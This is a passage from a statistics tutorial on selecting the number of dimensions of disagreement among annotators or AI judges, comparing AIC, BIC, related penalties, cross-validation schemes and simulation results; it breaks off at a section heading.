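The running example assumes normally distributed data and uses large-sample approximations, and here the analyst also knows that the noise variance is 1. Adding a second dimension introduces a loading for each of the 30 items, but one loading is redundant because the axes can be rotated, so the model gains 29 parameters. In general, going from k to k + 1 dimensions with p items adds p − k parameters.

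A dimension with signal strength s lowers the expected deviance by n × (s − 1 − ln s). For the second dimension, the reduction is 200 × (2.5 − 1 − ln 2.5) = 117. The deviance falls by about one more unit per added parameter because the new loadings also fit some of the noise.

| Dimension | Parameters added | Gain from signal | Gain from noise | Total gain | AIC penalty | BIC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
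| First | 30 | 642 | 30 | 672 | 60 | 159 |
| Second | 29 | 117 | 29 | 146 | 58 | 154 |
| Third | 28 | 8 | 28 | 36 | 56 | 148 |

AIC keeps two dimensions and BIC keeps one, although the population has three. BIC favours one dimension over two by only 8 units, while the gain in fit from the second dimension varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 30. BIC would therefore keep two dimensions in about four samples out of ten, and with about 20 more annotators it would do so in the average sample.

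The table understates the gain from the third dimension. One unit per parameter is a good approximation only when the signal is strong enough to show where the dimension lies. When the signal is weaker, the fitted dimension follows the direction in which chance variation is largest. The third eigenvalue in the sample is about 1.9, so the third dimension lowers the deviance by about 52, not 36. That is still below the AIC penalty of 56, but close enough for AIC to keep three dimensions in some samples.

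The same formula converts the penalties into cut-offs for sample eigenvalues. The second dimension has an expected eigenvalue of 2.75, and keeping it requires at least 1.97 under AIC and 2.80 under BIC. In data with no dimensions, the AIC cut-off for the largest eigenvalue is 1.99, almost the same as the 95th percentile used in parallel analysis, 1.98. With 30 items and 200 annotators, AIC is therefore about as strict as that version of parallel analysis, and BIC is much stricter.

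### Prediction and the true number

AIC estimates how well a model would predict a new sample of the same size. The fit to the original sample is too favourable by about one unit of deviance per parameter, and errors in the estimated parameters worsen the fit to the new sample by about another unit per parameter. AIC corrects for both by adding two units per parameter to the original sample's deviance. Cross-validation estimates much the same quantity by testing predictions directly.

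By this standard, the second dimension lowers the deviance in a new sample by 117 − 29 = 88. The third raises it by about 20, because the errors in its 28 estimated loadings add more deviance than the 8 its signal removes. An analyst who wants accurate predictions should leave out the third dimension, even though it exists.

BIC approximates a Bayesian comparison of how probable the data are under each model, averaged over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand. Taken literally, the difference of 8 in the running example means odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of one dimension over two, if both models seemed equally likely at the start. BIC favours the wrong model this strongly partly because it implicitly allows for a wide range of loadings, most of them far from those that fit, which counts against a dimension of moderate strength.

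The usual argument for BIC is consistency, meaning that the probability of choosing the true number of dimensions approaches 1 as the sample grows. With a fixed set of items, the improvement in fit from a real dimension grows in proportion to the number of annotators, while the BIC penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number. The improvement from a false dimension stays bounded, so the rising penalty eventually excludes it. *A generalized information criterion for high-dimensional PCA rank selection* (2020) cites a proof that BIC is consistent in this setting and AIC is not. In an idealised population with 30 items and no real dimensions, AIC keeps a false one in about 4 per cent of samples of 200 annotators, rising to about 15 per cent with unlimited annotators.

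Consistency is a weak guarantee at realistic sample sizes. The gain from the third dimension in the running example grows by only 0.04 per annotator, so BIC needs several thousand annotators to retain it. The guarantee also assumes that there is a true number of dimensions. Where there is no clear last dimension, BIC will keep more dimensions as the sample grows. Two studies of the same population could then report different numbers because one had more annotators.

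### When the number of items grows too

*Consistency of AIC and BIC in Estimating the Number of Significant Components* (Bai, Choi and Fujikoshi, 2018) examines the case where the numbers of items and annotators grow together. This changes which criterion is consistent. According to the summary in *High dimensional PCA* (2020), AIC is consistent if the real dimensions are strong enough to meet a "gap condition", while BIC is not consistent when signal strength stays bounded.

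Suppose the analyst in the running example has 2,000 annotators and 300 items, ten times as many of each, and the second dimension still has a signal strength of 2.5. Its gain is now about 1,480. The AIC penalty is 598, but the BIC penalty is about 2,270, because both the number of parameters and the penalty per parameter have risen. BIC therefore rejects the dimension by about 800 units, compared with 8 in the original example.

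This result depends on what the new items measure. For the signal strength to stay at 2.5 across 300 items, each item must depend much less on the dimension than before. If the new items load as strongly as the old ones, the signal strength rises to 16 and BIC keeps the dimension easily. BIC's failure is therefore a concern mainly for long questionnaires that cover many subjects, where a dimension may affect only a few items or all of them weakly.

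AIC can also miss real dimensions in large tables. At the running example's ratio of items to annotators, the gap condition requires a signal strength of about 1.58, but a dimension becomes detectable at 1.39. *Detection of the number of principal components by extended AIC-type method* (2017) reports that AIC tends to keep too many dimensions when the number of items is fixed, but that in simulations it tends to keep too few when the numbers of items and annotators both grow and the signals are weak. The same reversal appears in *Estimation of the number of principal components in high-dimensional multivariate extremes* (2025), which applies both criteria to data on extreme events.

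### Which n, and which parameters?

In a complete questionnaire, n could be the number of annotators or the number of answers. The running example has 200 annotators and 6,000 answers, so the BIC penalty for the second dimension would be 154 or 252, respectively. The right choice depends on how the model treats annotators' positions.

A marginal likelihood averages over each annotator's possible positions, leaving only the item parameters to estimate. The annotators are the independent observations, so n is the number of annotators. The calculations above use this approach. A joint likelihood estimates a position for every annotator, which is easier to compute for large or incomplete tables. It also needs one more parameter per annotator for each additional dimension, so the number of parameters grows with the sample. The standard arguments for AIC and BIC do not allow for this growth.

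Bai and Ng (2002), in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*, addressed the problem for economic data, in which many series run over many periods. They proposed criteria that are consistent when both sides of the table are large, whatever the relation between the two. In one version, with a noise variance of 1, the penalty for each dimension is

larger side of the table × ln(smaller side)

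In the running example, the penalty for each dimension is 200 × ln 30 = 680. Under a joint likelihood, a dimension lowers the deviance by 200 times its sample eigenvalue, so the rule keeps dimensions with eigenvalues above ln 30, or 3.4. It keeps one dimension, as BIC does.

The penalty has this form because a false dimension can lower the deviance roughly in proportion to the number of rows or columns in the table, whichever is larger. In the running example, the reduction is up to about 385. A consistent penalty must grow faster than this reduction but more slowly than the gain from a real dimension.

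### Binary answers and incomplete tables

Chen and Li (2020), in *Determining the Number of Factors in High-dimensional Generalised Latent Factor Models*, extended the approach to binary answers and tables with many gaps. Their model adds each item's own average to the contribution from the latent dimensions, then applies the logistic function to the sum. The logistic function turns a table of log-odds with two dimensions into a table of probabilities that two dimensions cannot reproduce exactly, so criteria designed for linear models work poorly on such data.

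Chen and Li's penalty for each dimension is M × ln(answers ÷ M), where M is the larger of the number of annotators and the number of items. When annotators outnumber items, answers ÷ M is the average number of answers per annotator. This is a sensible measure of the available information because an annotator's position can be inferred only from their own answers.

Suppose 1,000 annotators each compare 20 pairs of AI responses. A model that guessed every answer by coin toss would have a deviance of 27.7 per annotator. The penalties for adding one dimension under a joint likelihood, ignoring the item parameters, are as follows:

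| Criterion | Penalty per annotator | Share of coin-toss deviance |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2.0 | 7% |
| Chen and Li | 3.0 | 11% |
| BIC, n = annotators | 6.9 | 25% |
| BIC, n = comparisons | 9.9 | 36% |

If the n in BIC's penalty is the number of comparisons, BIC favours adding a dimension only when doing so reduces the deviance by more than a third of its value under 50/50 guessing. Few dimensions of human disagreement are likely to do that, so this form of BIC will tend to select models in which annotators barely differ.

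Chen and Li's proof allows some annotators to answer many more questions than others, and allows missing answers to depend on annotators' positions. But once the positions and item parameters are known, whether an answer is missing must not depend on what it would have been. Annotators who skip a question because of their particular opinion about it would break this condition. *A Latent Variable Approach to Learning High-dimensional Multivariate longitudinal Data* (2024) extends the criterion to people who answer the same items on several occasions, and counts every answer in the logarithm.

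Chen and Li tested their criterion on simulated binary data with three dimensions, running each setting 100 times. With 100 annotators, 100 items and dimensions of about equal strength, it kept too many dimensions in 47 runs when the data were complete and in all 100 when half the answers were missing. With 500 annotators, 100 items and one dimension weaker than the others, it instead kept too few dimensions in 10 runs with complete data and in 98 with half the answers missing. With at least 300 items, it made no errors in any setting.

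Chen and Li point out that both kinds of error occur because the penalty ignores the shape of the table. In the Gaussian approximation, a false dimension can improve the fit by about 4 units per annotator in a square table, but only about 2.1 when there are five times as many annotators as items. With 100 items and no missing entries, the penalty is 4.6 per annotator in both cases, which is barely high enough for the square table and more than twice as high as necessary for the other. Most surveys of moral opinion have many more annotators than items, so the more likely error for them is keeping too few dimensions.

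### Three, one or five personality traits

Chen and Li also applied their criterion to a personality questionnaire designed to measure three traits: extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism. In this dataset, 824 British women answered all 79 yes-or-no items. The penalty is about 3,600 per dimension.

| Dimensions | Deviance | Fall in deviance | Deviance plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63,263 | | 66,864 |
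| 2 | 57,683 | 5,580 | 64,884 |
| 3 | 53,883 | 3,800 | 64,684 |
| 4 | 51,225 | 2,658 | 65,627 |
| 5 | 48,812 | 2,413 | 66,814 |

The lowest total is at three dimensions. After rotation, each dimension closely matches one of the intended traits, and an earlier cross-validation of the same data also found three.

AIC and BIC would retain very different numbers of dimensions given the same deviances. Each extra dimension adds about 900 parameters under the joint likelihood, so its AIC penalty is about 1,800, and AIC would retain all five dimensions. The BIC penalty for each extra dimension is about 6,000 if n is the number of annotators and 10,000 if it is the number of answers, and BIC would retain only one dimension in both cases.

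Chen and Li's criterion selects three dimensions by a narrow margin. The third dimension lowers the deviance by 3,800 against a penalty of 3,600, so a penalty 6 per cent higher would have given two. Their theorem does not determine the penalty that precisely. Half or twice the recommended penalty would also be consistent as the table grows, but on this questionnaire half would give at least five dimensions and twice would give one. The cross-validation and the match with the questionnaire's design are better reasons than the theorem to accept three dimensions.

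### Counting disagreement between judges

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, use BIC in a model that separates disagreement from consensus. The model describes how judges choose between pairs of items, such as AI responses or the systems that produced them. The judges may be people or language models. The log-odds that a judge prefers item i to item j are

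sensitivity × (consensus score of i − consensus score of j) + Σ position × (loading of i − loading of j)

The sum runs over the dimensions of disagreement. Sensitivity measures how strongly a judge follows the shared ranking. The loadings must be perpendicular to the consensus scores, so no dimension can repeat the consensus. The number of dimensions can be zero, which would mean that judges differ only in sensitivity. This number is therefore easier to interpret than the one in Shenfeld and colleagues' formula, which may count consensus as a dimension.

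For r dimensions of disagreement, the BIC penalty is

r × (judges + items − r − 3) × ln(comparisons)

With 4 judges, 8 items and 800 comparisons, as in some of the paper's simulations, one dimension costs 8 × 6.7 = 53.

Yu and colleagues prove that this criterion is consistent as the number of comparisons grows while the judges, the items and the pairs each judge compares stay fixed. The result requires each combination of judge and pair to approach a stable share of all comparisons. Every judge's pairs must also link all the items, directly or through a chain of comparisons, and no choice between a linked pair may be completely certain. The reasoning is then the same as for a fixed set of items, with comparisons in place of annotators.

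These conditions suit language models, which researchers can question as often as they like. In studies of people, researchers usually get more data by recruiting more annotators instead of asking the same ones to repeat a comparison hundreds of times. Each new annotator adds parameters, so the theorem does not apply. For the survey of 1,000 annotators, this criterion's penalty would be roughly 9.9 per annotator, as in the last row of the table. Even the paper's data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, are far from the theorem's limit. They contain 9,937 comparisons by ten language-model judges, and each judge compared each of its pairs fewer than six times on average.

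The paper's other quick option is a scree plot. The analyst estimates every judge's scores directly, subtracts the consensus part, and looks for a bend in the plot of what remains. Yu and colleagues treat this only as a heuristic because these estimates are unstable. In their simulations, estimating all the scores first and then reducing them to a few dimensions was less accurate and more variable than fitting the dimensions from the start. Errors in the scores add variance, which can blur the bend or look like another dimension.

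Yu and colleagues prefer BIC when the data fit their model well, or when there is too little computing power for cross-validation. They used cross-validation for their four real datasets, all of which had language models as judges.

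## How does held-out likelihood choose, and what has to be held out?

AIC adds a penalty to a model's fit to estimate how well the model would predict new data. Held-out likelihood tests the prediction directly. The analyst hides some of the judgements, fits the model to the rest, and calculates the probability the fitted model gives the hidden ones. Efron (1986) explains in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* that the fit to the visible judgements is too favourable because the analyst uses them both to fit the model and to check it.

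### The procedure

Cross-validation repeats the test until the analyst has hidden every judgement once:

1. Divide the judgements at random into groups of about equal size, called folds.
2. Hide the first fold. Using only the visible judgements, calculate the item averages and fit models with 0, 1, 2 and more dimensions.
3. Calculate the deviance of the hidden judgements under each model.
4. Do the same for every other fold, then add up the deviances for each number of dimensions.
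5. Keep the number with the lowest total, or the smallest number whose total is within one standard error of the lowest.

The item averages belong in step 2 because averages from the full table would include the hidden answers. The list of models should start at zero dimensions, since annotators may not differ in any patterned way. A tutorial for questionnaire data, R-bloggers' *Selecting the Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2023), compares models with one to ten factors, so it cannot return zero. It uses ten folds and repeats the procedure ten times, which helps because the folds are random. The SAS documentation warns that two researchers with the same data may end up with different models unless they use the same random seed.

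### Why accuracy is a coarser score

When annotators choose between two AI responses, researchers often report accuracy, the share of held-out choices that the model predicts correctly. Accuracy depends only on which response the model gives the higher probability, so a correct prediction made with 51 per cent probability counts as much as one made with 99 per cent.

Suppose annotators belong to two equally large camps. One camp prefers response A 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. A model without dimensions predicts 75 per cent for everyone, while a model with one dimension can give each camp its own probability. Both models predict A for every annotator, so both are 75 per cent accurate. Their likelihoods differ, because adding the dimension lowers the average deviance per answer from 1.12 to 1.00.

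Likelihood also penalises overconfidence. If a model gives a probability of 1 per cent to the response an annotator chose, that answer adds 9.2 to the deviance, compared with 1.4 if the model had given it 50 per cent. A few such answers can outweigh many small improvements, so it is worth checking whether a handful of annotators decided the result.

### Why hiding whole people can fail

Cross-validating principal components by hiding whole annotators does not work, as Perry (2009) explains in *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning*. This method finds the dimensions from the remaining annotators, then measures how well those dimensions reproduce the hidden annotators' answers. But reproducing a new person's answers requires knowing that person's position on each dimension, which can only be worked out from those same answers.

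Suppose a sixth person, Fay, joins the five annotators in the invented table and rates the four cases 10, 8, 7 and 3. After subtracting the item averages, her entries are +4, +2, 0 and −2. The table below compares two ways of testing the dimensions on her. In the first, the analyst calculates her position from all four entries and then reproduces the same four. In the second, he or she calculates it from three entries and predicts the fourth, for the burnt flag. The third dimension contrasts the soldier with the flag. It does nothing to describe the original annotators, because each of them has the same entry for both cases.

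| Dimensions | Squared error in reproducing all four entries | Prediction for the flag from the other three (true entry: −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | −2 |
| 2 | 6 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | −6 |

The error in the first test falls with each added dimension and would reach zero with four. It can never rise, because each dimension gives the analyst another number to fit to Fay's own answers. In the second test, the worthless dimension makes the prediction much worse.

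Holding out whole people works with a full likelihood. A factor model uses its covariance matrix, BBᵀ + Ψ, to assign a probability to a complete row of answers without first estimating the person's position. An unnecessary dimension then lowers the held-out likelihood, because the model assigns too much variance to a direction in which people hardly differ.

An older method for principal components hides one cell at a time and combines two fits, one without the cell's row and one without its column. Neither fit uses the hidden cell, but Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, report that the error typically still falls with every added dimension. The two fits also don't determine the sign of each dimension, so the method takes it from a fit to the full table, which includes the hidden cell.

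### Hiding single cells

The chemist Svante Wold proposed a better method in 1978, in which the analyst hides cells scattered across the whole table so that every annotator and item keeps most of its answers. Owen and Perry report that Wold recommended four to seven groups of cells, each running along diagonals of the table. The analyst then fits the dimensions with an algorithm that can handle missing cells. The algorithm alternates between estimating the positions from the current loadings and estimating the loadings from the new positions. The product of position and loading predicts each hidden cell.

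Researchers who study networks face the same difficulty. Li, Levina and Zhu (2016), in *Network cross-validation by edge sampling*, point out that splitting a network's members into groups deletes the links between the groups and so destroys part of the structure. They split the pairs of members instead. A table of judgements is also a network, linking annotators to items, and hiding pairs means hiding cells. Chakrabarty, Sengupta and Chen (2025), in *Network Cross-Validation and Model Selection via Subsampling*, fit models to several smaller networks that share some members, then test them on pairs from different networks. They use the shared members to line up the axes of the separate fits. In their numerical tests, this was much faster than existing methods and often more accurate.

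Cell hold-out suits incomplete tables, such as Community Notes ratings, because the fitting algorithm already has to handle gaps. But the analyst can hide only answers that people chose to give, so a good score doesn't show that the model would predict what they think of the items they skipped.

### Hiding a block

Bi-cross-validation hides the answers of some annotators to some items. This divides the table into four blocks:

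| | Held-out items | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out annotators | A (hidden) | B |
| Other annotators | C | D |

The analyst fits the dimensions to block D alone. Block C then gives the loadings of the held-out items, by regressing the answers in it on the positions found in D. Block B gives the positions of the held-out annotators in the same way, from the loadings found in D. Multiplying the new positions by the new loadings predicts block A. As a single formula, the prediction is

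B × D(k)⁺ × C

where D(k) is the best approximation to D with k dimensions, and the sign ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which does the work of dividing by a matrix.

To predict Ada's entry for the flag in the table of five, the analyst puts her other three entries in B and the other four annotators' entries for the flag in C. For simplicity, this example keeps the original item averages. With two dimensions, the other four annotators' entries give weights of −⅓, −⅓ and ⅓ for the factory owner, the landlord and the soldier. Ada's entries for those cases are 3, 1 and −2, so the prediction is −1 − ⅓ − ⅔ = −2, which matches her actual entry. With one dimension the prediction is −1.5, and with none it is 0. Owen and Perry prove that the prediction is exact when the table has no noise, the number of dimensions is right, and D still contains all of those dimensions.

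When the data are noisy, the size of the hidden block affects the result. Owen and Perry's theory suggests that hiding a small block leads to keeping too many dimensions, and hiding a large one to keeping too few. In their simulations, hiding half of the annotators and half of the items worked well. Perry derived a formula for the best size in large tables, which puts about 22 per cent of the cells in D if the table is square and fewer if it is not. For the running example's 200 annotators and 30 items, the formula gives 14 per cent, or a block of about 29 by 29. That is little data for fitting several dimensions, so the analyst has to average over many random blocks.

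The basic method also assumes that all items are equally noisy. *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis* (Owen and Wang, 2015) drops this assumption by alternating between estimating the dimensions and estimating each item's noise variance. It stops after three rounds because, with more rounds, an item's noise variance can shrink towards zero, which makes the likelihood grow without limit.

Bi-cross-validation ignores patterns that involve very few people or items. Cara's unusual view of dog-fighting produced a principal component of its own, but nothing in the other answers predicts that view, so keeping the component would not improve the score. Owen and Perry consider this robustness desirable, but warn that the method may find too few dimensions when the data contain many tiny groups of nearly identical rows.

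### What each split tests

The choice of what to hide determines which kind of prediction the analyst is testing.

| Hidden | Prediction tested |
|---|---|
| Single cells | New answers from known people to known items |
| Whole annotators | How the answers of new people vary together |
| Whole items | Known people's answers to new items |
| A block of annotators and items | New people's answers to new items, given their answers to other items and other people's answers to these |

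A company that wants to personalise an AI system for its existing users should test the model on new answers from those users. A claim about the number of dimensions in a population must be tested on new people, and a claim that the dimensions extend beyond one questionnaire must be tested on new items. A model fitted only to a table of answers cannot predict answers to a new item, because it has no loadings for that item. A model that can calculate an item's features from its text, such as Shenfeld and colleagues', avoids this problem.

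Judgements that are near-copies of each other need to be held out together, which random division does not ensure. Suppose two of the 30 items in the running example were rewordings of the same question, with identical noise. The pair would create an extra dimension with a signal strength of 2, stronger than the real third dimension. If only one of the two answers were hidden, the model could use the extra dimension to predict it from the other, which would improve the held-out likelihood. Hiding both answers together removes this advantage.

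Conversations with AI systems cause the same problem, since one turn can produce several comparisons of the same responses. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, therefore hold out whole turns. For their synthetic data, they hold out whole prompts with all their responses. They explain that splitting by pair would put the same response texts on both sides, so the model could memorise which response wins. Holding out the entire conversation is safer if later turns repeat or discuss earlier ones. No split removes a clue present in every row, such as the formatting difference between chosen and rejected responses that Eldagla and colleagues found in the released preprocessing of LoRe, another personalisation method.

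A person's mood can also affect all their answers in one sitting, so the visible answers help to predict the hidden ones. To test for lasting differences between people, the analyst needs hidden answers from another day.

### The link with AIC

Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, examined cross-validation that leaves out one observation at a time. In a large sample, the total log-probability of the left-out observations is approximately

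log-likelihood of the full fit − number of parameters

Multiplying this by −2 gives AIC. The derivation assumes that the analyst fits each model by maximum likelihood, that the model is true, and that a single set of parameter values fits the population best. If the observations are annotators, leaving out one at a time should therefore select about the same number of dimensions as AIC.

The idealised running example, with normally distributed data and a known noise variance of 1, allows a direct check. The large-sample approximations below are for models fitted to 200 annotators and scored on the complete answers of another 200.

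| Dimension added | Change in held-out deviance | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|
| First | −610 | 100 |
| Second | −90 | 30 |
| Third | +35 | 10 |

Held-out likelihood keeps two dimensions, as AIC does. Adding each of the first two changes the held-out deviance by almost exactly as much as it changes AIC. Adding the third raises AIC by only about 4 but the held-out deviance by 35. Stone's approximation fails here because the fitted third dimension mostly follows chance patterns. The variance along it is about 1.9 among the original annotators but only about 1 among new ones. Each new annotator therefore adds ln 1.92 + 1/1.92 − 1 = 0.17 to the deviance, or 35 for 200 people.

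Ten-fold cross-validation fits each model to 180 of the 200 annotators, which only slightly reduces the gain from the second dimension. With two folds, each model is fitted to 100 annotators and the gain falls to about 60. Small training sets therefore favour fewer dimensions.

Like AIC, cross-validation can also select a model with a superfluous parameter, however much data there is. Stone shows that if two models are both true and the larger has one superfluous parameter, the difference in their cross-validated deviance follows a fixed distribution in large samples. Under that distribution, cross-validation selects the larger model about 16 per cent of the time.

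### The one-standard-error rule

According to the SAS documentation, models with fewer components often have an error only slightly above the minimum. The one-standard-error rule therefore keeps the smallest model whose score is within one standard error of the best.

Analysts can calculate that standard error in two ways, and in the running example the choice changes the answer. The total deviance of the two-dimensional model has a standard error of about 110. The one-dimensional model is 90 worse, so under the rule the analyst would keep one dimension. But most of that standard error comes from people whose answers are hard to predict under any model. If the analyst subtracts one model's deviance from the other's for each person, this shared variation cancels and the standard error of the difference is 30. The difference of 90 is then three standard errors, so the analyst keeps two dimensions.

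The second calculation is better for comparing models because it measures the uncertainty of the comparison itself. Readers can't tell from "We used the one-standard-error rule" which calculation the analyst used.

### When a real dimension makes predictions worse

Owen and Wang divide real dimensions into four classes by strength. Undetectable dimensions are too weak to separate from noise. The analyst can detect harmful dimensions but can't estimate them accurately enough to improve predictions. Useful dimensions improve predictions, and strong ones are almost impossible to miss.

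These classes apply when the analyst either keeps each principal component at full size or drops it, which statisticians call truncation. With 30 items and 200 annotators, Perry's formula puts the limit for usefulness at a signal strength of 2.46, compared with a detection limit of 1.39. A dimension with a strength of 2 would therefore be harmful. Its sample eigenvalue would be about 2.3, above the noise edge of 1.9, so a method based on eigenvalues could correctly find it, but including it would raise the squared error per annotator from 1.0 to 1.6.

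The next table gives the same squared error for the three dimensions of the running example, with the noise variance still 1. The last column gives the error after shrinkage, which means multiplying each component by the factor that minimises the error.

| Dimension | Left out | Included at full size | Included with the best shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Second | 1.50 | 1.45 | 0.79 |
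| Third | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

Adding the second dimension at full size barely improves the estimate, although the dimension is real and easy to detect. The likelihood favoured it much more clearly because the factor model allows for error in each annotator's estimated position. Adding the third dimension at full size makes the estimate far worse. The rise in held-out error shows that a third dimension would not help with these data, but not that the population lacks one.

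### Penalties and the number of dimensions

With the best shrinkage, the third dimension does not increase the error, because its shrinkage factor is zero. Perry shows that any detectable dimension reduces the error when the analyst shrinks it correctly. The held-out error then falls until the model includes the useful dimensions and stays level after that, so it no longer has a clear minimum.

Most models of AI preferences shrink their weights by penalising large ones. AIC's parameter count describes these models poorly because the penalty stops the parameters from varying freely. Liu proves that, for squared error, cross-validation of a penalised model is asymptotically equivalent to John Moody's criterion, which replaces the number of parameters with a smaller "effective" number. A strong penalty can keep that number almost constant as the analyst adds dimensions.

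Eldagla and colleagues' results on Community Alignment, a dataset of choices between AI responses, fit this pattern. Their penalised model predicted hidden choices about 3 percentage points better than a standard reward model, whether it had one dimension or twenty. LoRe roughly matched the standard model with one dimension and fell about 3 points below it with five or more. It predicted 99.5 per cent of its training choices but only 61 per cent of the hidden ones. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the gap to regularisation (the use of penalties), but the two methods also differ in other ways, such as whether weights can be negative. Extra dimensions did no harm under this penalty, but the results give no reason to prefer twenty dimensions to one.

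Eldagla and colleagues chose their penalties with eight dimensions and reused them for every other number. This keeps the penalties constant, but penalties that suit eight dimensions may be too strong or too weak for two. It is fairer to find the best penalty for each number of dimensions before comparing the numbers. The resulting curve of held-out loss will often be flat, and the smallest number within one standard error of the lowest point is then a better choice than the lowest point itself. The analyst should choose the penalties and the number of dimensions on one set of hidden judgements, then report how well the final model predicts a separate set.

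Differences between fits can also come from the fitting algorithm. In Eldagla and colleagues' tuning runs, changing only the random starting values moved validation accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while changing the penalty moved it by about 0.1. They therefore started every run from the same values, to avoid choosing a penalty just because its run had a lucky start.

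## Which rule finds the right number when the truth is known?

With real data, nobody knows the true number of dimensions, so when two rules disagree there is nothing to check them against. Simulations avoid this problem. The researcher chooses a number of dimensions, generates many datasets from it, and counts how often each rule returns that number. The running example works the same way on a small scale. It is an idealised illustration with normally distributed data and large-sample approximations, and with 200 annotators it gives these results:

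| Rule | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis | 2 |
| AIC | 2 |
| Held-out likelihood | 2 |
| BIC | 1 |
| True number | 3 |

All four rules keep too few dimensions here, but they can keep too many in other populations. Simulation studies therefore vary the population and the questionnaire.

### Equally strong dimensions in clean data

Caron (2025), in *A Comparison of the Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test to Other Stopping Rules*, compared five rules on 24 items with one, two, three, four, six or eight dimensions. Within a scenario, every item had the same loading on its own dimension, from 0.4 to 0.8, and every pair of dimensions had the same correlation, from 0 to 0.3. With samples of 120, 240 or 480 people, there were 360 scenarios, and Caron ran each 1,000 times.

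One of the rules was parallel analysis with the average as its threshold. The other four work as follows:

- The Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test (NEST) is a close relative of revised parallel analysis. At each step, it simulates over a thousand datasets with the dimensions accepted so far and uses the 95th percentile as its threshold.
- The sequential chi-square test asks whether the correlations that a model leaves unexplained are larger than chance would produce. The analyst adds dimensions until the test is no longer significant.
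- The Hull method is an automated scree test. It looks for a bend in the fit of the models instead of in the eigenvalues.
- The empirical Kaiser criterion, which Braeken and van Assen proposed, multiplies the average of the remaining eigenvalues by the noise edge. Its threshold never falls below 1.

When the true number of dimensions was one or two, parallel analysis, NEST and the empirical Kaiser criterion were right in about 99 per cent of samples. The chi-square test and the Hull method were right in only about 80 per cent. When they were wrong, the chi-square test usually kept too many dimensions and the Hull method usually kept too few.

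With six or eight dimensions, all five rules tended to keep too few. NEST and parallel analysis remained the most accurate, and correlations between dimensions affected NEST less. Parallel analysis did better in some scenarios with loadings of 0.4, partly because its threshold, the average, is more lenient than NEST's 95th percentile. The empirical Kaiser criterion did badly because it always rejects dimensions with sample eigenvalues below 1, and weak dimensions can fall below that.

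Some of these scenarios are too hard for any rule that uses only eigenvalues. With eight dimensions, three items each, loadings of 0.4 and correlations of 0.3, the signal strength of every dimension after the first is

(1 + 2 × 0.4² − 3 × 0.3 × 0.4²) ÷ (1 − 0.4²) = 1.40

The detection threshold for 24 items and 120 people is 1 + √(24 ÷ 120) = 1.45. In the large-sample approximation, seven of the eight dimensions are therefore undetectable, so a low score in this scenario is weak evidence that the rule is poor.

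### Minor dimensions change the ranking

Caron's populations fit a factor model exactly, which real populations probably never do. Lim and Jahng tested what happens when the fit is only approximate. In half of their conditions, they added three minor dimensions for each main one, which together contributed about a tenth of each item's variance. They counted a rule as correct only if it returned the number of main dimensions.

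The table shows how often four procedures were correct when answers were continuous and there were two, four or six main dimensions.

| Procedure | No minor dimensions | With minor dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel analysis, component eigenvalues, average | 71.7% | 58.4% |
| Parallel analysis, common-factor eigenvalues, 95th percentile | 78.1% | 22.8% |
| Revised parallel analysis, component eigenvalues, 95th percentile | 76.7% | 20.7% |
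| Comparison data | 67.3% | 35.6% |

The refinements of Horn's method have an advantage only in the first column. With minor dimensions, revised parallel analysis kept 1.4 dimensions too many on average. Horn's original threshold is too strict after the first dimension, which helped here because it excluded most of the minor dimensions.

This weakens the case for NEST, which is nearly the same test as the revised procedure in the table and so would probably also keep minor dimensions. Caron's results show that NEST works well when there are no minor dimensions.

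Whether keeping a minor dimension is a mistake depends on what the analyst wants to count. Lim and Jahng put the minor dimensions into the data, so they were real. A rule that detects them gives a poor count of the main dimensions but a better count of all the ways people differ.

Lim and Jahng recommend examining the model that parallel analysis selects, along with the models that have one dimension more and one fewer. They illustrate why with two populations, each with 12 items. One has four dimensions that correlate at 0.3, with three items each and loadings of 0.4. The other has three uncorrelated dimensions, with four items each and loadings of about 0.50, 0.30 and 0.25. In samples of 100 people, the fourth eigenvalue has almost the same distribution in both, so a researcher can't tell from it which population the data came from.

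### What makes a dimension hard to find

Lim and Jahng also varied the size of the loadings, the correlations and the answer format. The next table gives the accuracy of parallel analysis using component eigenvalues and the average threshold, again for populations with at least two main dimensions.

| Condition | Continuous answers | Four ordered answers | Two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loadings of 0.5 to 0.7 | 81.4% | 69.0% | 66.7% |
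| Loadings of 0.3 to 0.5 | 48.7% | 39.1% | 32.5% |
| Correlations of 0 to 0.3 | 76.5% | 64.5% | 60.7% |
| Correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 | 53.6% | 43.6% | 38.6% |
| Two dimensions | 83.0% | 73.0% | 71.2% |
| Six dimensions | 45.7% | 35.2% | 29.6% |

Low loadings make the later eigenvalues smaller by reducing the variance that the items of one dimension share. Strong correlations between dimensions also make them smaller, by moving variance into the first eigenvalue. There are more chances for a rule to give the wrong number when the population has six dimensions than when it has two.

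The number of items per dimension matters for the same reason as the loadings. In another of Lim and Jahng's examples, 100 people answer four items with loadings of 0.4 on one dimension, and three or four items on a second, uncorrelated dimension. If the second dimension has four items, its average eigenvalue falls below the 95th-percentile threshold once their loadings drop to 0.34. If it has three, its average eigenvalue is below the threshold even with loadings of 0.40.

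### Correlated dimensions with four items each

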